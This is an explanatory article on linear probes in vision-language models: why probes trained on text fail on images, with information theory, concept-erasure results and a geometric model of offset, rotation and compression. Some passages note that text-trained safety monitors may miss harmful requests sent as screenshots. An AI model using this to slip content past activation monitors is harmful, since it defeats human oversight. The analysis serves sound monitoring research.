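# Linear probes trained on text and tested on images: what transfer failure reveals about whether a concept is hidden or destroyed

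## Linear probes and models that take both text and images

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), working with image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers because one can take readings at many points in a network without changing it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes later uses of probes, including ranking vision systems, finding the state of the board inside a model trained on the game Othello, and looking for a representation of falsehood inside language models.

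Many current models accept images as well as text, so a researcher can train a probe on text and then run it, unchanged, on images. This is called cross-modal transfer (a modality is a kind of input). The probe often does worse on images, and its score can fall to chance. The model may then hold no information about the concept when its input is an image, or it may hold the information in a form that this probe cannot read.

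### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at every token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in some larger models.

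A ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 320 activations, but a probe needs a single vector per input, so the researcher has to choose a layer and one or more token positions. The choice of layer matters a good deal. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error rate of 99% at the input and 31% after the last block of layers. For position, a common choice is the last token, because in most language models each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it, so only the last one has access to the whole sentence. The other common choice is pooling, or averaging the activations over several positions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, combined the two by averaging over the last eight tokens of each prompt.

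### How to train a probe

Take "contains a dog" as the concept. A researcher collects a few hundred sentences, half of which mention a dog ("A dog sleeps on the porch") and half of which do not ("A kettle boils on the stove"), labels them 1 and 0, runs them through the model and records one activation h for each. The probe gives every activation a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. A positive score means "dog". Only the component of h that lies along w affects the score; an activation can move any distance at right angles to w and the probe will register nothing.

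Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the weights that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over the training examples, where y is the label, usually with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The difference of class means is cruder. One averages the activations of the dog sentences, averages those of the others, and takes w = μ₁ − μ₀, with b = −½ w·(μ₁ + μ₀) so that the boundary falls halfway between the two averages. This takes no optimisation at all, but it ignores how activations vary within each class, which logistic regression can take into account. The two methods can give noticeably different directions from the same data.

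A good score on the training sentences proves very little, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, even random labels. Researchers therefore score a probe on examples held out from training. The way they split the examples also matters. Tsatsos trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, using pairs such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process. He kept each type of harmless prompt on the same side of the split as its harmful counterpart, so each probe was tested on types it had not seen in training. For the dog probe, the equivalent precaution is to keep all sentences built from one template on the same side of the split.

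### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly using a score threshold, normally zero. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive example scores above every negative one, and 0.5 is chance level.

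Suppose a probe scores three dog sentences 2.1, 1.4 and 0.6, and three non-dog sentences −0.5, −1.2 and −1.9. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. If we subtract 3 from every score, all six fall below the threshold, so the probe labels them all "no dog" and accuracy drops to 50%. AUROC is still 1 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of examples. If one photograph in ten contains a dog, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, though its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC is the better measure of whether a concept is readable, but it can overstate how well a probe will work in use. A filter that blocks requests has to apply a threshold, and if that threshold is in the wrong place, the filter will make errors even when the probe ranks the examples perfectly.

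### Two designs

Contrastive models have two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The best-known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For text, CLIP takes the top-layer activation at the token that marks the end of the text and applies a linear projection. The image encoder has its own projection. Each projection produces an embedding, a single vector for the whole text or image. Both embeddings have the same number of dimensions, and CLIP rescales each to unit length. A training batch of N matched pairs gives N² possible combinations of image and text. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

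The other design starts from a language model and feeds images into it. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the three usual parts: a vision encoder, a projector that maps image features into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the language model. In the first version of LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, the projector was a single trainable matrix. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder of Gemma 3, a more recent model, cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, averages the resulting 4,096 vectors down to 256, and projects those to the width of the language model. The 256 image tokens are then placed in the prompt alongside the text tokens.

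Models that take both text and images differ in how much image training changes the language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and a six-billion-parameter language model, and trained only a linear map between them on image captioning. They found that the language model could describe pictures and answer questions about them about as well as systems with more trainable parts. It had been trained only on text, so it processed the image vectors using only what it had learned from text. This gives some reason to expect a text probe to work on images, but only limited reason, because the projected vectors do not correspond to actual words. In LLaVA-Next, a later model in the LLaVA line, the developers also fine-tuned the language model, so even its text activations may differ from those of the original.

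### Which vectors a probe can compare

In a contrastive model, a probe trained on text can be applied directly to images only at the final embeddings. The earlier layers of the two encoders belong to different networks, often with different widths, and even when the widths match, a given coordinate in one need not correspond to the same coordinate in the other. Two unrelated models present the same problem. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares averaged activations from language models with image vectors from DINOv2, a separate vision encoder. Researchers can measure how similar two such spaces are in structure, but they need a map between them to run a probe trained in one on vectors from the other.

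In a language model that receives image tokens, text and images share one residual stream, so a probe from any layer will at least run on both. Researchers can average over the image tokens, as *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) did in LLaVA-Next. It trained linear probes to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and they did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of dedicated vision encoders. Averaging can weaken the signal from small objects. A dog that occupies 16 of Gemma's 256 image tokens contributes a sixteenth of the mean, unless earlier processing has spread the information to other positions. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a weighted average of the patches instead.

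Alternatively, one can put the same short instruction after each sentence and each photograph and read the activation at its last token. The词 word and its position are then the same in both modalities, which makes the comparison cleaner, provided that information from the image has reached that position. Rajaram and colleagues tested when it gets there by setting all image tokens to zero at a chosen layer. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence, which suggests that the text positions had already taken up the information they needed. A last-token probe in a very early layer could therefore fail only because the image information has not yet arrived. A researcher who trains on the last token of sentences but tests on the average of image tokens changes both the modality and the choice of tokens, and so can't tell which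 caused a failure.

### The basic experiment

To test transfer for the dog probe, a researcher trains it on sentences, checks it on held-out sentences, and freezes w and b. The researcher then runs photographs through the same model, takes activations at the same layer, pools them in a comparable way, and scores them with the frozen probe. A second probe, the native probe, is trained on photographs and tested on held-out photographs. It shows how well a linear classifier can do on images at that layer, so its score is the baseline for judging the transferred probe.

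Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, ran the experiment on CLIP embeddings with two datasets, COCO and ImageNet. COCO contains captioned photographs, and the task was to identify which of 80 kinds of object, such as dogs, were present. For ImageNet, they wrote the training text by inserting the 1,000 category names into 80 stock phrases. The COCO scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of object. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

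| Classifier trained on | Tested on | COCO, macro F1 | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.663 | 99.7% |
| Text | Images | 0.483 | 49.5% |
| Images (native) | Images | 0.679 | 70.9% |

On COCO, the transferred classifier lost a good part of its performance but stayed far above a random linear classifier, which scored 0.044. F1, like accuracy, depends on a threshold, so the drop alone does not establish that the scores were in the wrong order. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 49.5%, and the native probe is needed to separate the effect of transfer from the difficulty of the photographs. The native classifier reached only 70.9% on the same photographs, so transfer accounts for about 21 points of the drop. The other 29 arise because photographs are harder to classify than stock phrases that contain the category name. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer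 to the stock phrases, which they say were too uniform to teach the classifier good boundaries. If so, the fault lies in the training text, and we can learn little about CLIP from it.

Text-trained probes that also work on images would be useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is often easier to generate varied sentences, by combining attributes with templates, than to collect photographs of the same things. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, name the need for labelled data and a separate classifier for every model as the main drawback of probing. Developers of safety monitors also tend to start from text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports small classifiers that detect harmful content from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, with F1 scores between 83% and 99% on three text benchmarks,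 and leaves other modalities to future work. If an operator moved such a monitor to a model that accepts pictures, a harmful request in a screenshot would reach it as image tokens, which were absent from its training data.

Suppose the dog probe, trained on text, has an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out sentences and 0.50 on photographs. If a native probe, trained on photographs, scores 0.95 at the same layer, the information is present in the model's activations but hidden from the text probe. If the native probe also fails, the two results don't establish whether the information is missing. It may still be present in a form that no linear classifier can read, an earlier layer may have held it before later ones destroyed it, or the vision encoder may never have picked it up.

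## Absent, present and readable: what each claim says

An AUROC of 0.50 for the dog probe on photographs is not enough to conclude that the model does not represent dogs in images. That conclusion could also mean any of four things. Y is the label (1 if the photograph contains a dog, 0 if not) and H is the activation, and both vary from one photograph to the next.

1. H carries no information about Y. Photographs with and without dogs produce the same distribution of activations, so no reader of any kind could do better than guess.
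2. H carries information about Y, but no linear reader can extract it.
3. Some linear reader can extract Y from H, but the text-trained probe cannot.
4. An earlier layer carried information about Y, and H no longer does.

A concept is hidden if some reader can recover it from H but the probe cannot. This includes cases where a different linear reader would work and cases where only a nonlinear one would. The concept is destroyed if some reader can recover it at an earlier point in the model but none can at a later one. It was never encoded if it is absent from every point the researcher examined. For example, a dog that occupies three pixels of a large photograph may vanish when the software shrinks the picture to the encoder's input size, before the model computes any activations.

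### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a label by its entropy,

Ent(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

which is 1 bit when half the photographs contain a dog. The mutual information between label and activation is the amount by which knowing H reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y; H) = Ent(Y) − Ent(Y | H)

The mutual information I(Y; H) is zero exactly when Y and H are independent, and here it is 1 bit if the activation always determines whether there is a dog. Claim 1 is that I(Y; H) = 0.

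Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because it depends on the true probability of a dog given each possible activation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show what a probe can contribute. A probe assigns a probability q(y | h) to each label, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y | h) over labelled examples. On average this can't fall below Ent(Y | H), and the two are equal only if the probe's probabilities are the true ones. Therefore

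I(Y; H) ≥ Ent(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

A probe that is always 90% confident in its answer and is right 90% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so H carries at least 0.53 bits about dogs. A probe that answers "50%" for every photograph has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the bound becomes I(Y; H) ≥ 0, which is always true. A transferred probe could even give 90% to the wrong answer every time. Its cross-entropy would be 3.3 bits and the bound −2.3 bits, but reversing its answers would classify every photograph correctly. A low score therefore never puts an upper limit on the information in H.

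Mutual information also cannot grow as a network processes its input. If the network computes H₂ from H₁ alone, then I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁), which is the data processing inequality. In a language model, H₁ has to include the activations at every token position, because attention moves information between positions. The last token can gain information about a photograph from one layer to the next, as it did in Rajaram and colleagues' LLaVA-Next experiments. Information lost at one position has not necessarily been destroyed, because another position may still hold it.

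### Why an invertible map loses nothing

Suppose a layer applies a function f that has an inverse. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives

I(Y; H) ≥ I(Y; f(H)) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(f(H))) = I(Y; H)

so all the terms are equal and f has lost nothing. Rotations and shifts are invertible, and so is shrinking one coordinate to a millionth of its size. Any of these can ruin a fixed probe.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard text-only language models, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same last-token activation. This can hold even though individual layers do not look invertible (normalisation discards the scale of a vector, for example, and attention averages over many positions), because the result only has to cover the finite set of prompts a model can receive. With smooth activation functions,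 the squared distance between two prompts' last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero. Randomly drawn weights therefore give different prompts different activations with probability one, and the paper proves that this remains true after training by gradient descent.

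They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error from the activations at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, identifies the difficulty as computing the inverse efficiently, since only one prompt can be correct.

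If the text fully determines a label, the result implies that I(Y; H) equals Ent(Y) at every layer, even in an untrained network, because the proof covers random weights. As Nikolaou and colleagues point out, a probe's failure on text therefore does not indicate missing information.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem, so their theorem does not settle the case of photographs. Some steps in image processing discard information, such as Gemma 3's averaging of patch vectors, but two photographs with different contents are still very unlikely to have identical activations. The proof also ignores the rounding that real hardware does, although no collisions appeared when they rounded the weights of several models to four bits. To establish destruction in the strict sense, a researcher would have to use a finite sample to show that photographs with and without dogs have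 the same distribution of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a list of failed probes can't show that. A workable claim that a model destroys a concept has to name the readers that could recover it earlier but can't recover it later.

### The dispute over simple probes

Most researchers had preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of finding structure in the activations. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to favour probes that do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Pimentel and colleagues rejected this reasoning. They argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound on it, and the best probe is the one with the highest bound, however complex. They saw no difference between learning the task from activations and finding that the activations encode it.

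Awkwardly, their argument implies that we would learn about English but nothing about BERT, a language model that researchers probed heavily at the time, if we had a perfect probe. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different activations, so those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that even large, carefully tuned probes can miss information that activations contain. They estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 trained networks each time, and compared the results with fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine the word, so they cannot contain less information than its fastText vector. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was no higher. In Turkish, 0.36 bits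 of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data.

The argument for simple probes is that it matters how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and agree that a simple probe may reveal how a model organises what it encodes. They urge the field to define ease of extraction rigorously but do not attempt a definition themselves. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the disagreement over method by showing that controls on the labels and controls on the representations are equivalent, provided both are randomised. For a probe moved from text to images, ease of extraction is more useful to measure than the amount of information present. Raw pixels contain at least as much information about dogs as any activation computed from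 them, but nobody would expect a linear probe on pixels to detect dogs.

### Usable information

A definition was in fact available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a family V of permitted readers. For a reader f in V, let f[h](y) be the probability it gives to label y after receiving activation h. Then

Ent_V(Y | H) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[h](y) ]

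is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can approach. Ent_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that receive no activation, and the usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(H → Y) = Ent_V(Y) − Ent_V(Y | H)

The family must include the option of ignoring the input, which ensures that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains all linear classifiers, it measures what the best linear probe for these inputs can extract, and a native probe estimates this. The frozen text probe belongs to a much smaller family, consisting of itself and the constant answers. With "lin" for the linear family, the four claims become:

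| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| H carries no information about Y | I(Y; H) = 0 |
| H carries it, but no linear reader extracts it | I(Y; H) > 0 and I_lin(H → Y) = 0 |
| A linear reader extracts it, but not the text probe | I_lin(H → Y) > 0, and the text probe does no better than a constant |
| An earlier layer held it and a later one does not | I_V(H_early → Y) > 0 and I_V(H_late → Y) = 0, for a stated V |

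Measured values are seldom exactly zero, so in practice these are differences of degree. Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate V-information from samples with a known margin of error if the family of predictors is not too complex.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power one could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information about the message's topic. But a classifier with limited computing power can find the topic only after decryption. A layer can similarly make information usable by a linear probe. A linear probe f applied to the output of a layer t computes f(t(h)) from the layer's input h. If t is linear, this function is also linear and the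 probe gains nothing, but if t is nonlinear, it can be a function that no linear probe on h could compute. This is how Alain and Bengio's probes could improve with depth in ResNet-50 even though mutual information cannot have increased.

Usable information can also recover after it falls, but mutual information cannot. Suppose a linear probe finds a concept at layer 10, fails at layer 20, and finds it again at layer 30. If the researcher has read every token position, layer 20 must have held the information in a form the probe could not read.

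### The exclusive-or

The exclusive-or is the smallest example of a label that is fully present but linearly unreadable. Suppose an activation has two coordinates: x₁ is 1 if a photograph shows a dog, and x₂ is 1 if its caption mentions a dog. The label Y is 1 when exactly one of the coordinates is 1, and all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common.

| x₁ (photograph) | x₂ (caption) | Y (disagree) |
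|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither coordinate alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it, so I(Y; H) is 1 bit. Both classes have the same average activation, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of class means gives w = 0. Logistic regression also gives w = 0, assigning a probability of 0.5 to all four cases, and its accuracy is 50%. AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of w, so no direction ranks the cases better than chance. A threshold set by hand can get three of the four cases right, as the rule x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 does, but no straight line gets all four.

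A reader with one nonlinear unit can. The score

x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, which gives an accuracy of 100%. If the next layer of the network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and stores it as a third coordinate, a linear probe on that layer also reaches 100%. Mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, while linearly usable information has gone from 0 to 1 bit.

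Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *SynCo*, ran what amounts to a larger version of this example. *SynCo*, which is still under review, presents a method for training models on several inputs at once. In one test each input was a pair of images, which served as the two modalities. The first image had one of ten textures and the second one of ten colours. Yarici and AlRegib fixed a one-to-one matching between textures and colours, and the label recorded whether a pair obeyed it. They then trained linear probes on different parts of the model:

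| Representation | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two single-image representations, joined end to end | 50.00% |
| Best linear prediction of the fused representation from those two | 50.00% |
| Fused representation, computed from both images together | 77.58% |
| Fused representation minus the linear prediction | 87.24% |

The probe on the single-image representations performs at chance for the same reason as in the exclusive-or case. If the mismatched pairs cover the remaining combinations evenly, each texture and each colour is equally common in both classes, so the class averages are the same.

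The success of the fused representation does not by itself prove that the joined vectors held the answer, because the network computes the fused representation from the images, not from those vectors. In another experiment, they replaced the linear prediction with nonlinear networks that received only the single-image representations. A linear probe reached 59.75% on the output of a two-layer network and 71.47% on the output of a four-layer transformer. By the data processing inequality, the inputs to these networks must have contained information about the match. Each replacement required a new training run, so strictly this conclusion applies to vectors closely related to those that scored 50.00%, not the exact ones.

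### Nonlinear readers in vision-language models

Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, looked for a similar gap in full vision-language models. Each puzzle had six images that followed a rule, six that broke it, and one more to classify. Their linear reader averaged the activations over each image's tokens and assigned the final image to the group with the closer mean. With Qwen2.5-VL 72B, it was right 86.8% of the time on the vision encoder's output and 74.8% at the language model's last layer. Despite this drop, the information must have survived somewhere, because the model itself answered 93.6% of the puzzles correctly. It may have been in a nonlinear form, or at text positions that the averages left out. A nearest-mean rule with twelve examples is also weaker than the best linear classifier, which could explain some of the drop. In Pixtral 12B,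 the linear reader's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.0%.

In other cases a nonlinear classifier does almost no better than a linear probe. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compares a linear probe with a kernel classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, on image features from a frozen CLIP encoder. The kernel classifier was better by at most 0.02 on any split of the data. The exclusive-or example shows that linear probes can miss a concept completely, but not how often they do.

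### Erasing what linear readers can use

Researchers sometimes try to make a concept unreadable, usually to stop a classifier from relying on gender or race, and their results show how much can remain when linear probes fail. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction it used from every vector, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier succeeds. In a test on word vectors with a male or female association, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A kernel classifier, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so one nonlinear classifier can fail where another succeeds.

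*LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, yet linear classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure, removed 17 dimensions. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant answer if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are equal, the classifier then receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant answer. The method therefore rescales the activations so that their variance is the same in every direction, removes the directions in which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. Of all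 linear edits that make the class means equal, with or without a constant shift, this one changes the activations least.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear readers. In the exclusive-or, the class means are already equal, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged, and the nonlinear reader would still score 100%. *LEACE* conjectures that, in general, no edit can defeat every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation, and notes that in the worst case a network could store a concept in encrypted form.

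The theorem is also about average loss, not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose two thirds of the positive examples score 1, the rest score −2, and every negative example scores 0. Both classes average zero, but a random positive outranks a random negative two times out of three, so AUROC is 0.67.

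Finally, erasure works on the kind of data used to fit it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP assumes new data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Making the class means equal on sentences does not make them equal on photographs, so an eraser fitted to text may leave the concept readable in images.

### From a failed probe to an absent concept

The argument from failure to absence has two premises:

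1. The text-trained probe scores at chance on photographs.
2. If the activations carried information about dogs, this probe would score above chance. **(False.)**
3. Therefore the activations carry no information about dogs.

The argument is valid and its first premise is a measurement, so its soundness depends on premise 2, which combines two assumptions. One is that any information in the activations would be linearly readable. The exclusive-or and the gendered word vectors are counterexamples. The other is that anything linearly readable in photographs would be readable with the weights and threshold fitted to text. This assumption fails whenever a probe trained on photographs succeeds and the one transferred from text does not.

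A failed native probe would not test the assumption about linear readability. Adding a kernel classifier might not settle the question either, as the gendered word vectors show.

A chance score shows only that this particular probe cannot find dogs in photographs. For a safety filter trained on text, such a result is a failure whatever the cause, but the repair depends on the cause. If the concept is hidden, a new classifier on the same activations may be enough. If the model destroys the concept partway through, the classifier has to read an earlier layer. If the model never encoded it, the repair requires a better vision encoder or a sharper picture.

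## How geometry makes a working probe fail

A text-trained probe for dogs can score at chance on photographs that an image-trained probe sorts almost perfectly. The activations for photographs with and without dogs form two distinct clouds, but both clouds fall mostly on the same side of the text probe's threshold, or they are separated along a direction that doesn't match its weights. A simple model of the two clouds predicts how much each kind of mismatch lowers the text probe's score.

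### Separation along the probe's direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation of photographs with a dog, μ₀ the average of those without, and Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. We assume that both classes have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread around their averages, with the same covariance matrix Σ. Σ describes how much each coordinate of the activations varies and how the coordinates vary together.

The frozen probe turns each activation into a score, w·h + b. On average, dog photographs score higher than the others by w·Δ, and within each class the scores have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The separation between the classes, in standard deviations, is

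d' = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The constant b cancels out, and so does the length of w. Only w comes from text; Δ and Σ describe the photographs.

To get AUROC, pick one photograph with a dog and one without. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of two independent scores add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

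where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the classes are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between their average scores, accuracy is Φ(d'/2). The largest possible d' belongs to the direction w = Σ⁻¹Δ, which a native probe approximates. A d' of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 93%.

The formula is a textbook result, and it describes real probes well. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) transferred text probes between datasets in three language models and found that the measured AUROCs were close to the predicted curve.

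### Offset

Suppose that photographs produce the same two clouds as sentences, but shifted by a fixed vector g. Contrastive models such as CLIP have a shift of roughly this kind, known as the modality gap. The shift adds the same amount, w·g, to every photograph's score, so AUROC stays at 0.98.

Accuracy can still fall sharply. With d' = 3 and the threshold at zero, the two classes initially have average scores of −1.5 and +1.5 standard deviations. If w·g is 3 standard deviations, the averages become +1.5 and +4.5. The probe still labels nearly every dog photograph correctly, but it also labels 93% of the other photographs "dog", and accuracy falls from 93% to about 53%. A shift of 1 standard deviation would reduce accuracy to 84%, and a shift of 2 would reduce it to 65%.

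Only the component of the offset g along the probe direction w shifts the probe's scores. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/64. If the activations vary equally in every direction, a random offset would have to be about 192 standard deviations long to shift the scores by 3 standard deviations. An offset along w can therefore ruin the probe even if it is much smaller than a harmless offset in a random direction.

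Changing the probe's threshold, b, fixes this failure. A researcher can do this without labels by subtracting the average text activation from each text activation and the average image activation from each image activation, provided that dogs are equally common in both sets. If half the sentences mention a dog but only one photograph in ten contains one, the average image activation lies close to the activations for photographs without dogs. The recentred probe then wrongly flags 38% of the photographs without a dog, compared with 7% when the threshold is set correctly.

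The right threshold can also differ between two sets of text. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the paired prompts he had trained his probes on. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. If the scores were Gaussian with an unchanged spread, the average score of an unsafe prompt must have dropped by about 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations. AUROC also fell, from between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest to between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, so the scores did not all shift by the same amount.

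With several classes, an offset can cause errors that no single threshold can fix. The probe has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class c, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The offset g adds w_c·g to the score of class c, and this amount differs between classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog would score 4 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat". If the offset adds −1, +1 and 0, the scores become 3, 4 and 1, and the probe predicts "wolf". The "dog" scores still rank all the photographs in the same order, so the AUROC for dogs against everything else doesn't change. The 1,000-class ImageNet accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for CLIP could have dropped partly for this reason.

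### Rotation

Now take away the offset, and suppose instead that the direction from no-dog to dog in photographs differs by an angle θ from the probe's direction. If the activations vary equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

d' = (|Δ| / σ) cos θ

The native separation is |Δ|/σ, so the transferred probe keeps a share cos θ of it. With a native d' of 3:

| Angle θ | Share kept | Transferred d' | AUROC | Accuracy, threshold at midpoint |
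|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.60 | 0.97 | 90% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 86% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 77% |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 50% |

Performance drops very little as the angle between the two directions grows from 0° to 45°, and most of the loss occurs in the last 30° before 90°. At 90° the probe is at chance and no choice of threshold helps, yet a native probe on the same activations still scores 0.98. Directions separated by a large angle can still be closely related. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of 90°, so a pair at 75° is far more alike than expected by chance, even though a probe moved from one to the other performs poorly.

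If image activations are rotated relative to text activations, the probe needs a new w or a map that rotates them back into alignment. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) fitted such maps for a model's internal representation of number. It moved the representation between text and image inputs and measured how much of the destination's own effect the moved representation reproduced. A fitted rotation recovered 0.718 of the effect on average. Adding a single scale factor raised this to 0.914, close to the 0.963 achieved by an unrestricted linear map, while random rotations recovered almost nothing. These results indicate that rotation and a change of scale can occur together.

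### Compression

In the third case the direction is right, but the image classes lie closer together along it than the text classes do. If the text classes are 3 standard deviations apart and the image classes are 1.5 apart, AUROC falls from 0.98 on text to 0.86 on images. If the image classes are only 0.3 standard deviations apart, a tenth of the text separation, AUROC on images is 0.58.

A rotation of 60° also gives 0.86, so the transferred score alone cannot distinguish the two. The native probe can, because it still scores 0.98 after the rotation but only 0.86 after the compression, when no other direction separates the classes any better. In this model, an offset or a rotation loses no information about dogs, whereas compression loses some because it makes the clouds overlap more.

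That holds only if the spread stays the same while the averages move closer together. A layer that multiplied every image activation by 0.1 would shrink the spread and the gap between the averages by the same factor, so d' and AUROC would not change. The scores could still land on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

Accuracy also depends on where the compressed classes end up. If both classes move towards their midpoint until the separation is halved, the text threshold is still in the right place and accuracy is 77%. If instead the no-dog class stays put and the dog class moves halfway towards it, the average dog photograph lands exactly on the threshold, and the probe misses half the dogs, up from 7%. The second case is worse for a safety filter, because the errors fall on the inputs it is meant to catch.

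### Scores well below chance

When the angle exceeds 90°, cos θ is negative and the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order. At 120°, with a native d' of 3, AUROC is 0.14. Replacing w with −w turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so this probe is as informative as one that scores 0.86. An AUROC of 0.5 is uninformative, but one far below 0.5 is evidence that the activations carry something related to the label.

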